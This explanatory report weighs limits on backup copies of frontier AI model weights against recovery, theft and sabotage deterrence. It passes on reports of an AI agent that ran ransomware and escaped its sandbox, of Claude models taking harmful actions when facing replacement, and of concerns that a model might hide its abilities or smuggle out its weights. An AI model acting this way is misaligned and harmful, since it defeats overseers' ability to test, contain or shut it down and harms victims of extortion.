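# Limits on Backup Copies of Frontier AI Model Weights Under Mutual Vulnerability

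## What a copy of an AI model is and what an attack can destroy

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Producing one takes thousands of specialized chips and months of work, and the result is a file of a few terabytes that its owner can copy in hours. A company that keeps a second copy in another building or country can lose its data center to a fire or a missile and still have the model.

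Whether governments should limit backup copies of frontier AI model weights is a new question in arms control. It arises from the theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which holds that the great powers restrain one another's AI ambitions because each can sabotage the others' AI projects. If that is right, a copy that survives sabotage is to some degree a defense against it, so the number of such copies matters to a deterrence regime that depends on sabotage. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a numerical cap (an agreed limit on the number, place, kind or age of copies), so any case for one must draw on arguments made for other purposes.

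### Weights, checkpoints, serving copies and backups

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a modest amount of code is enough to run the model from them. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the research organization RAND (2024) singles them out among an AI company's assets because they embody all the expensive inputs: chip time, data and improvements in method. To use the model without restriction, someone who holds the weights needs only its architecture, which is the layout of the network that the numbers fill in, and enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than training required. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

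A checkpoint is a snapshot that developers save during training so that they can resume from it if hardware fails, which happens often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of training at Meta in which unexpected failures stopped the job 419 times, nearly eight times a day. The paper's own design keeps snapshots in the memory of the same machine, in the memory of a neighboring machine in the same rack, and in remote storage. "Remote" here means outside the rack, so the storage can be in the same building. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of one training setup, describes a system that saves full checkpoints only to the training machine's own disk. Saving one takes about 70 seconds, and it is lost if someone replaces the machine. A project can therefore save its work many times a day and still have no copy that would survive the loss of the site.

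A serving copy is a copy of the weights loaded on machines that answer users or do internal work. A backup is a stored copy that its owner keeps only for recovery. A backup is off-site if it is stored away from the data center, and foreign if it is stored in another country. If an agreement required owners to report their copies, an undeclared copy would be one that the owner had not reported.

Serving copies usually come first, and in large numbers, because training now requires them before any customer uses the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. One pool of chips adjusts the weights while another runs the model to produce the attempts. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the second pool has two to three times as many chips as the first. Each replica of the model in the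 second pool holds the full weights and receives a new version after every second adjustment. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips to make its Beam model, generating more than 100 million attempts.

*ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing chips among many models, notes that the newest weights may have no stored file during reinforcement learning. The trainer sends each version directly to the running machines, which hold the only copies. When the system described in the paper needs another machine, it copies the weights from a healthy one already running them. A serving copy therefore also works as a backup, even though it wouldn't be listed as one.

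The number of copies grows again after a model is released. Mistral, a French AI company, states that its 675-billion-parameter Large 3 runs on a single server of recent Nvidia chips (a parameter here means one weight), so every such server running the model holds a full copy. The *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used up to 278 eight-chip servers to answer users over one day in February 2025. One copy can be spread over several servers, so these held at most 278 copies. The number of copies also changes automatically. According to *FlashBoot* (2026), which is about loading weights quickly, a service loads them afresh when it starts, when it wakes from idleness, when demand rises, and when a machine fails and has to be replaced.

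A cap that counted only backups would miss most copies of a model, because most are serving copies. This omission matters more for theft than for physical attack. Each serving copy may give a thief another chance to steal the weights, but three hundred of them in one building provide little more protection against a missile than one would. Serving copies are also lost when the power fails, and they are concentrated in the few large buildings that an attacker would target anyway.

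### How large a copy is

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter (8-bit numbers) and 2 terabytes at two bytes (16-bit numbers).

Published file sizes fit the arithmetic, though the newest files are smaller for their parameter counts. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the files of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Developers have since learned to store many of the weights in about half a byte each. Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026), in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, give about 1,560 gigabytes for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and about 893 gigabytes for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. They warn against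 deriving file sizes from parameter counts alone, because formats differ so much between models.

A checkpoint from which training can resume exactly is several times larger, because it must also hold the state of the optimizer. The optimizer is the algorithm that decides, after each batch of data, how far to move each weight and in which direction. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. One tracks the direction of recent corrections (the momentum) and the other tracks how large and erratic they have been (the variance). Adam also works from a more precise master copy of the weights. Han and colleagues add this up for a typical run:

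- 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights
- 12 bytes per parameter for the master copy and the two averages, which at 32 bits come to 4 bytes each

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on reducing checkpoint size, gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint taking at least seven times the space of the 16-bit model. It warns that without the optimizer's state, training may resume with large spikes or noisy updates. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls that state essential to a successful restart. A backup of the weights alone is therefore enough to run a model or start a new round of training from it, but not to resume an interrupted run cleanly.

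Fourteen is only a rule of thumb for Adam. *FlashNext-RL* documents a setup in which the full checkpoint was 923 gigabytes and the serving weights were about 225, a ratio of about four rather than seven. Parts of that model stay frozen during training, which presumably explains much of the difference, since frozen weights need no running averages.

Storage is no obstacle to any of this. The current standard for magnetic tape, LTO-10, comes in cartridges of 30 and 40 terabytes, as the LTO Program's *LTO-10 Technology* sets out. The larger cartridge is on sale, and the data sheet for Fujifilm's *LTO Ultrium 10 (40 TB) Data Cartridge* (2026) gives its dimensions as 102 by 105 by 21.5 millimeters, small enough for a coat pocket. It accepts up to 400 megabytes a second. (The label also promises 100 terabytes "compressed", but weights compress far less well than that figure assumes.)

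| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at 1 trillion parameters | Copies on one 40 TB cartridge | Time to write one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 8-bit | 1 | 1 TB | 40 | about 42 minutes |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | 20 | about 83 minutes |
| Full training checkpoint (Adam) | 14 | 14 TB | 2 | nearly 10 hours |

The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, but the conclusion would hold even if those models were much larger than assumed. A model ten times as big, stored at two bytes per parameter, would fill half a cartridge.

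Mistral's Large 4 took far longer to make than it would take to copy. It has a trillion parameters, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral then spent three more weeks improving the model before releasing the weights in late October 2026. Copying them to tape would take an hour or two. Large 4 is useful here only for this comparison, because anyone may now download it. RAND observes that once a model's weights are public, securing particular copies no longer has any value. A cap on copies would be equally pointless, so this report concerns only models that their owners keep closed.

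### What an attacker can reach

Besides weights, an AI project needs chips, a great deal of electric power and cooling, the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, and people who know how to put these together. Some of what these people know is never written down. RAND notes that a model's architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building.

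The table below shows how three means of attack could affect each of these parts. Many of the entries for hackers and insiders come from Hendrycks and colleagues; the rest follow from what each part is.

| Part of the project | Missile | Cyberattack | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Destroys those on site | Makes them fail more often, or attacks their cooling | Damages them, or tampers with them at the factory |
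| Power and cooling | Destroys them | Shuts them down | Shuts them down |
| Weights | Destroys copies on site | Steals, deletes or corrupts copies on a network | Does the same, and may reach offline copies |
| Code | Destroys copies on site | Steals, deletes or alters it | Steals, deletes or alters it |
| Training data | Destroys copies on site | Steals, deletes or poisons it | Steals, deletes or poisons it |
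| Staff knowledge | Kills or scatters the people who have it | Reads their messages, but cannot remove what they know | Carries it to a rival |

A missile can destroy any copy within its blast radius, but it cannot steal one or damage a tape two hundred kilometers away. Hackers can reach many sites at once, including any backup on a network, but they cannot reach a tape cartridge on a shelf until someone puts it in a drive. An insider with the keys to restore a backup can probably also copy or corrupt it.

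Corruption differs from destruction in that the victim may not notice it. An attacker who quietly alters the training data or the weights damages every checkpoint saved from then on, and regular backups will preserve the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers would struggle to spot this, because the results of training runs are unpredictable even without interference.

Of the items in the table, a backup can preserve only the weights, code and data, because they are information. A copy kept elsewhere preserves them completely. For chips and power stations, the closest equivalent is to keep spares.

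### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when their paper appeared. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they argue that a state falling behind in the race to build it has a strong reason to stop its rival from finishing. The rival could lose control of the AI, which would put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and perhaps gain a military advantage that leaves other states at its mercy.

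Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they call the attacks that sustain it maiming attacks. In these attacks, hackers, insiders or physical strikes sabotage a rival's AI project. In their theory, a state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project, so it holds back or reaches an agreement with them. They present this as a description of the great powers' current situation as well as a policy to adopt.

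The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that strikes first faces terrible retaliation, and that threat deters even though retaliation cannot undo the first strike. MAIM instead relies on the threat of sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds. Backups matter because the sabotage has to actually prevent that success, and if the victim can load a stored copy and carry on, the attack may only have delayed the project.

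Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Espionage against the developer's workplace messages, its staff's phones and its facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, quietly degrading training runs, or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them, and the deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
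5. Broader hostilities: large attacks on many data centers, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect the lower rungs of the ladder to suffice in most cases and consider physical strikes probably unnecessary. But backups are most effective against some of the attacks on those lower rungs. A clean backup almost completely reverses the deletion of code or weights, and it also reverses slow corruption if it predates the damage, but it can't replace a bombed data center. Backups may therefore push a would-be saboteur up the ladder, toward attacks on hardware.

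The theft of weights on the second rung differs from the rest because the victim loses its lead but can continue its project as before.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider how a state might escape the threat of attack, focusing on physical protection for data centers. They argue that no defense can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. They want states to agree not to attempt such protection, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defenses. An off-site tape backup costs almost nothing by comparison. It protects only the model's weights, but these are the most valuable thing the data center has produced. The case for a cap on copies depends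 on inferring from their argument that a backup belongs in the same category as a bunker.

MAIM relies on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can disable the other's AI project and both know it. Both the ability and the knowledge are necessary. If one state secretly keeps a complete set of backups abroad, with spare chips to run them, its rival still believes in its own threat, but the state with the backups does not and so is not deterred. If there are no hidden copies and the rival merely suspects them, it can still sabotage the project but may no longer trust that it can, so it may strike earlier or harder to be sure. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think that rumors alone of fortified data centers could be enough to cause alarm.

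### Three aims that pull apart

To recover from an attack or an accident, an owner of frontier weights needs several copies stored far apart, with at least one offline and at least one old enough to predate any tampering. But each extra copy increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy, while an attacker trying to destroy the model must reach all of them. If MAIM accurately describes what keeps the peace, the rivals as a group, more than any single owner, also have an interest in keeping each project vulnerable to sabotage by the others, so that no state believes it can safely make a bid for dominance.

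Recovery favors more copies, while protection from theft and openness to sabotage both favor fewer. But the two aims that favor fewer copies conflict on nearly everything else. Protecting copies from thieves means keeping them in secret locations behind thick walls, with as few people as possible knowing where the cartridge is. For sabotage to remain possible, a rival must know roughly where the copies are and be able to get at them.

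## The case for many copies: recovering from strikes, outages and sabotage

The case for backing up frontier weights starts from the ordinary practice of organizations that depend on their data, which is to keep spare copies. The usual rule of thumb, 3-2-1, is to keep three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. The other site matters most, because an event that destroys one copy, such as a fire in a server room, tends to destroy any others nearby.

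The rule applies especially strongly to weights because they cost far more to make than to copy. Mistral trained on 4,000 chips for two months, which is nearly 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the main training run would cost about $17 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and later improvements. A company that kept no second copy would look negligent to its insurers and shareholders, and a defender of backups would expect any government that wants to limit them to explain why the company should take that risk.

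Until recently the risk of losing a whole data center to an enemy was mostly hypothetical. In 2026 it happened several times.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026 Iran began striking Gulf states that host American military bases, in retaliation for a joint US-Israeli campaign against it. Drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

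Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power supply, close enough to the other zones to take over if one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers are responsible for their own backups outside the region. The March strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, and recovery failed for customers who relied on switching to another zone in the same region.

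On March 2, Amazon recommended that customers in Bahrain consider backing up their data outside the region if they could, in a status post preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In April, a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline. At the end of that month, Amazon told customers to move whatever they could still reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.

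*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes two updates from September 15 in which Amazon announced which data it could not restore. In the UAE, the loss covers data that customers kept only in one of the three zones, and repairs continue on the other two. In Bahrain, it covers all data that customers kept only in that region. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain spread over several zones and exceeded what even Amazon's multi-zone services could withstand. A customer who followed Amazon's standard advice and kept copies in two Bahrain zones could therefore have lost both.

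Amazon said most customers had already moved by then, using backups where they had them. Some had copied their data out while they could still reach it. An AI developer would have had ample time to copy a set of weights this way, since at least four weeks passed between Amazon's first advice to Bahrain customers and the loss of the region. But this was possible only for customers whose data had survived the first strike and who could still connect to it.

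The buildings have been much slower to recover than the data. Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and for Bahrain it promised only another update in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is now considering underground data centers, a protection that Hendrycks and colleagues expected to be slow and very expensive. Customers with remote backups did not have to wait for repairs, because they could rent machines in another Amazon region. But a developer that needs tens of thousands of specialized chips at once may not find them for rent.

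### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

In mid-September 2026, Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers, and its defense ministry called the campaign a "digital detox". Ukraine answered on October 7 with a drone strike on a data center owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. Just over a week later, it had hit the three largest of Yandex's six data centers, according to Uren's *Russia's Digital Detox Boomerang* (2026). Russians across the country had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around.

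It is unclear whether Yandex permanently lost any data, but the damage to its hardware probably matters more. The struck data centers housed its three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips. Russia will likely have difficulty replacing them because it lacks access to advanced American chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Even with backups of all its models, Yandex would not have enough machines to run them. After the Gulf strikes, by contrast, Amazon's customers had plenty of machines available elsewhere, but some had nothing to load onto them.

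Neither campaign hit a frontier training project. The Amazon sites provided general cloud services. Yandex trains AI models, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and it expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. The closest case is Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus that Iran has explicitly threatened. The campus was originally meant to cover ten square miles, and the UAE is reportedly reviewing the plan.

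The strikes are good evidence that states at war will bomb data centers, and that copies in one metropolitan area can all be lost at once. They are weaker evidence about sabotage under MAIM, where the attacker would aim to stop a particular model from being built. Iran and Ukraine wanted to disrupt daily life and to retaliate, and they did both whether or not their victims had backups.

### Ransomware built to destroy AI models

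Criminals targeted model files in July 2026. The security company Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for an operator that relies largely on an AI agent to carry out its attacks. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026), who directs Sysdig's threat research, describes the operator's first attack as the earliest documented case of a language model running an extortion operation from start to finish. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* adds that a person still chose the victim and set up the servers.

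The agent got in through an internet-facing server running Langflow, a free tool for building applications with language models. The server still had a flaw that Langflow's developers had fixed more than a year earlier. From there the agent collected passwords and attacked a separate production database, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying a ransom.

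Later in July the operator returned to the same Langflow server with a new program, ENCFORGE. It looks for about 180 file types, including the standard formats for weights, checkpoints and training datasets (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). The agent first had to escape the isolated environment in which Langflow ran. It wrote a series of scripts, correcting the faults in each, and had one that worked in under five and a half minutes.

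Clark estimates that rebuilding a single fine-tuned model (one that a company has trained further on its own data) costs a typical business $75,000 to $500,000, and one run of ENCFORGE would encrypt every such model on shared storage. Clark doesn't name a victim or say how many models were lost. The Langflow server may have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted for the attacker to read and a "jail" that captured the files the attacker saved. ZeroFox, however, treats the server as a real victim's. The episode shows that someone has built a weapon against stored models and tried to use it, but not how much damage the weapon has done.

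A backup would be unusually effective against ENCFORGE, which cannot send files out, so its operator cannot threaten to publish or sell what it encrypts, as many ransomware groups now do. The operator has leverage only if the victim has no other copy. Clark writes that encrypted models often cannot be restored, which can only be true of those without a clean backup. ZeroFox thinks such models are common because companies often back them up poorly. The backup has to be out of the attacker's reach, so Clark recommends snapshots that are offline or immutable (stored so that nobody can alter them).

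Even then, restoring a snapshot recovers the model only as it was when the owner took the snapshot. Clark warns that the victim can lose weeks or months of training, and that if the training data was on the same machine, the victim must reconstruct it before redoing that training. A frontier developer's frequent checkpoints would help little if the intruder could reach them too. In that case, the developer's loss would depend on how often it sent a copy off-site. If it sent one every week, it would lose at most a week of work, or about an eighth of a two-month training run.

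### Deterrence by denial

Clark observes that ransomware operators bet on their victims having no backups. If enough victims were known to have good backups, attacks would stop being profitable and fewer criminals would attempt them. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve anything. The more familiar deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation.

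In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find the analogy weak in several places, including the chance that an attack succeeds. A nuclear strike is almost certain to devastate its target, but a maiming attack may not stop an AI project, because the victim can rebuild its data centers or move training to other facilities. In future, the victim may also be able to spread training over many sites or put it underground. A state that cannot be confident its attack will work cannot credibly threaten it. The attack may also invite retaliation, possibly nuclear, which makes the threat even less credible.

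On this view, the United States does not have to accept MAIM. It could commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects against attack, and make it hard for a rival to know how advanced they are or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. It appeals to its supporters because it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which MAIM is supposed to rule out.

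They do not discuss backups of weights, but their argument depends on having them. Training can move to another facility only if a recent checkpoint gets there. If the attack destroyed every copy, the new facility would have to start from the beginning.

Backups provide deterrence by denial only if a potential attacker suspects they exist, so an owner would want rivals to know that there are copies but not where they are. This may take no effort. Copies cost so little that any competent intelligence agency should assume a frontier developer already has several. If agencies do assume this, backups are probably already providing whatever deterrence they can, and a further copy would add little.

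A more serious problem with the argument is that a backup protects only against an attacker who wants to destroy the model. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM maintains that states are fully capable of crippling any project that needs a vast concentration of chips. A surviving backup doesn't change that, so it won't deter a rival that would be satisfied with delaying the project until the chips are replaced.

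### Copies held abroad

A small country may have nowhere within its borders far enough from danger to store its backups. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, keeps many of its public records only in digital form, so losing them could erase the proof of who owns what and who is a citizen. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies in a government-owned data center there. The arrangement is usually called a data embassy.

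Estonia's part of the data center in Luxembourg is legally slightly different from an embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies, was not written to cover server rooms, so Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on similar protection in a separate treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission, and its courts may not have the contents searched or seized. Estonia chose ten databases to keep there, including the population, land and business registers. The arrangement is meant to let the Estonian state keep functioning even if an invader holds its territory.

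Ukraine had no such arrangement when Russia invaded in February 2022. Its law had kept government data out of commercial clouds until parliament changed it about a week before the invasion. Amazon then brought in suitcase-sized storage devices, Ukrainian officials filled them with state records, and Amazon copied the records to its data centers abroad. By the end of 2022, Amazon reported holding more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data from ministries, universities and businesses. The copies were kept in ordinary commercial facilities under contract, without the special immunity that Estonia had negotiated. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in June 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile had struck a Ukrainian government data center.

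Ten petabytes would hold about 5,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. If a government at war could move that much data out of the country, a developer could move one model out if it acted before the strikes. Keeping data inside the country also has risks. Uren thinks Russia's policy of digital sovereignty makes it more vulnerable than Ukraine to strikes on data centers.

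Yet frontier weights would be harder to store safely abroad than a land register. Luxembourg has little use for Estonia's property records, whereas almost any host would find a frontier model valuable, and a treaty of immunity would protect the copy only if the host honored it. Encrypting the copy and keeping the key at home would prevent the host from using the model, but the host could still refuse to give the copy back, perhaps under pressure from the same rival that had just destroyed the original. Most frontier developers are also private companies, which cannot sign treaties. Unless its government negotiated on its behalf, a company's backup would be subject to the host's courts and police like any other property.

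Storing backup copies also endangers the host country. The UAE and Bahrain became targets because of the American bases on their soil, and storing a great power's spare AI models would give that power's enemies another reason to attack the host. The owner may see this as an advantage, since a rival that wants to destroy every copy must widen the war to a third country, but the host is unlikely to agree. Legal protection does not remove the danger. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law that allows foreign customers' data in its data centers to remain under the law of their home countries, but this did not prevent the drone attacks.

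A copy stored abroad must also be retrievable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned in October 2026 that if fighting resumed, undersea cables would be targets along with the data centers they connect. If the cables were cut, a backup on tape could still be flown back.

### Keeping retired models, and when to delete them

Some copies are kept for reasons unrelated to war. The American developer Anthropic promises in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a low-cost first step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

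Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value a particular model and miss it after it is retired. Researchers can learn by comparing old and new models. In tests, some Claude models have taken harmful actions when facing replacement with no other recourse, and the company hopes that a model will find retirement less alarming if its weights survive. Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the record with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

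The commitment does not specify how many copies the company will keep or where, so one copy of each model would satisfy its wording. But as with any other valuable file, a single copy makes it hard to keep a promise meant to last for the life of the company. The commitment would also conflict with any cap that required owners to delete old models.

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the promise for safety reasons. He accepts that users and researchers have reasonable grounds for wanting old models kept, and he thinks the possibility of AI welfare deserves some precaution. But he rejects the argument about models that resist shutdown. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy because they fear how an AI will react to the alternative, they should never have deployed that AI.

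Häggström's main objection concerns a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, but he considers the tests unreliable, partly because a capable enough model might hide what it can do, and partly because users of earlier models kept discovering new abilities for months. A developer might therefore find that a model already in use for some time is extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. The developer must be able to shut it down quickly. If the developer keeps the weights, someone might steal them, or the model or a related one might smuggle them out. Häggström concludes that in a severe enough case the company ought to break its promise, and that since such a case is plausible, it should not have made the promise.

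The objection applies to backups generally. A developer that follows good practice, keeping copies offline, off-site and perhaps abroad, makes its model very hard for anyone to destroy, including itself. To be sure the model was gone, the developer would have to find and wipe every copy.

One of Häggström's readers suggested moving a dangerous model to an offline, high-security facility, letting safety researchers study it there for a limited time, and permanently deleting it on a set date. The laboratories that hold the last official stocks of smallpox virus work similarly, but with no set date for destroying them. Isolation would make theft over a network impossible while still giving researchers a chance to learn how the model became dangerous. Insiders could still take it, and the people guarding it might find reasons to postpone the deletion. Häggström has allowed that such storage may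 make sense in some circumstances, but he does not want a company's earlier promise to keep the weights to influence that decision. Anthropic's published commitment makes no exception for a dangerous model.

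## The case for few copies: limiting theft

A developer that loses every copy of a model can train another, but it cannot undo a leak, because whoever has the file can duplicate it as easily as the developer can. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks seem to have begun with extra copies that the developers had given to outsiders, rather than with break-ins at the developers. Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers, and a copy was on a public forum about a week later. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

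### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, supplied much of the vocabulary that developers and policymakers now use to discuss weight theft. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and storming the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

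One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is to look for a poorly guarded copy. A backup, a researcher's working copy or a checkpoint left over from training may lack the protections around the main copy, sometimes because the security team doesn't know it exists. A single such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. RAND's examples come from outside AI. Attackers exploited backups of Uber's user databases that the company kept in a less secure environment, and a thief took a laptop holding 17.5 million people's records from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

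RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. The table gives the requirements that bear most directly on copies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Keep weights inside the organization, with best-effort encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights only on servers, and prevent or search for untracked copies |
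| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few centrally managed locations, and let at most 20 people make copies |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolate each copy physically, with tightly controlled links to the outside |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network, or tamperproof hardware that cannot output the weights |

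From Level 2 up, RAND considers it critical to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on knowing where the weights are. Level 3 comes closest to a cap on copies, requiring that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy and that the total stay within a number fixed in advance. RAND leaves that number to the company and allows separate copies for training, research and production. The experts disagreed more about how many people should have access than about how many copies should exist. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access to them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

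This advice concerns only theft. RAND acknowledged that keeping a model available also matters but left it out of the study. The omission is clear at Level 5, where the benchmark forbids any alternative way to recover a key, so if the owner loses it, the data "are lost forever". A developer worried about missile attacks would be unlikely to choose that rule for its last surviving backup.

In 2024 RAND judged Level 5 impossible with existing technology. RAND's later report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built Level 5 facilities for running trained models and concludes that proven technologies are enough to build them today. They would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a company that serves the public from hundreds of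 machines and changes its models every few months.

### How far developers have followed the advice

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that in May 2025 most frontier developers were between Level 2 and Level 3 of RAND's benchmark. A few might have been attempting parts of Level 4, and some were well below the rest. The estimate is personal, since the companies do not state their levels publicly. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants American developers to be able to reach Level 5 within three years. Thiergart also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which the benchmark does not allow at Level 2 or above.

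In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the security would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for physical security as it builds more data centers of its own. Its published security goals don't cover how many copies of its model weights it keeps, but the public version omits some details that might help attackers, so the company may have an internal limit.

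In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. This restricted who could hold a copy but not how many copies they could make.

Security at the higher levels slows research and costs money, so a developer that adopts it alone may fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now makes this argument about some of its own earlier promises, which it says make sense only if other companies match them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, therefore opens with recommendations for the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these include protecting against insiders,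 including the chief executive, with RAND's Level 4 as a reference point. If the leading companies will not tighten security unless their rivals do, they are unlikely to limit their copies unilaterally either.

### How much risk another copy adds

Suppose an owner keeps *n* copies at *n* separate sites. Let *p* be the chance that thieves steal any particular copy in a year, and *q* the chance that an attack on all the sites destroys any particular copy. If what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others:

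- The chance that thieves get at least one copy in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.
- The chance that at least one copy survives the attack is 1 − *q*^*n*.

The risk of theft rises almost in proportion to the number of copies, while each additional copy improves the chance of survival much less than the one before.

The table sets *p* at 2% and *q* at 30%, which are illustrative figures, not estimates. The last two columns keep the same risks for a single copy but assume that copies share some of the dangers. A weakness that exposes every copy at once accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the 2% theft risk, and an event that destroys every copy at once accounts for 10 points of the 30% risk of loss.

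| Copies | Theft in a year, independent | Survival of an attack, independent | Theft in a year, partly shared | Survival of an attack, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 70.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 99.8% | 4.0% | 90.0% |

If the risks are independent, going from one copy to three raises the model's chance of surviving an attack by 27 percentage points and the chance of theft by only 4. But the theft risk recurs every year, while the backups help only if an attack comes. If losing the model were exactly as bad as having it stolen, a second copy would be worth keeping if the chance of an attack exceeded about 9% a year. That threshold rises to about 30% for a third copy and nearly 100% for a fourth, and a fifth would never be worth keeping.

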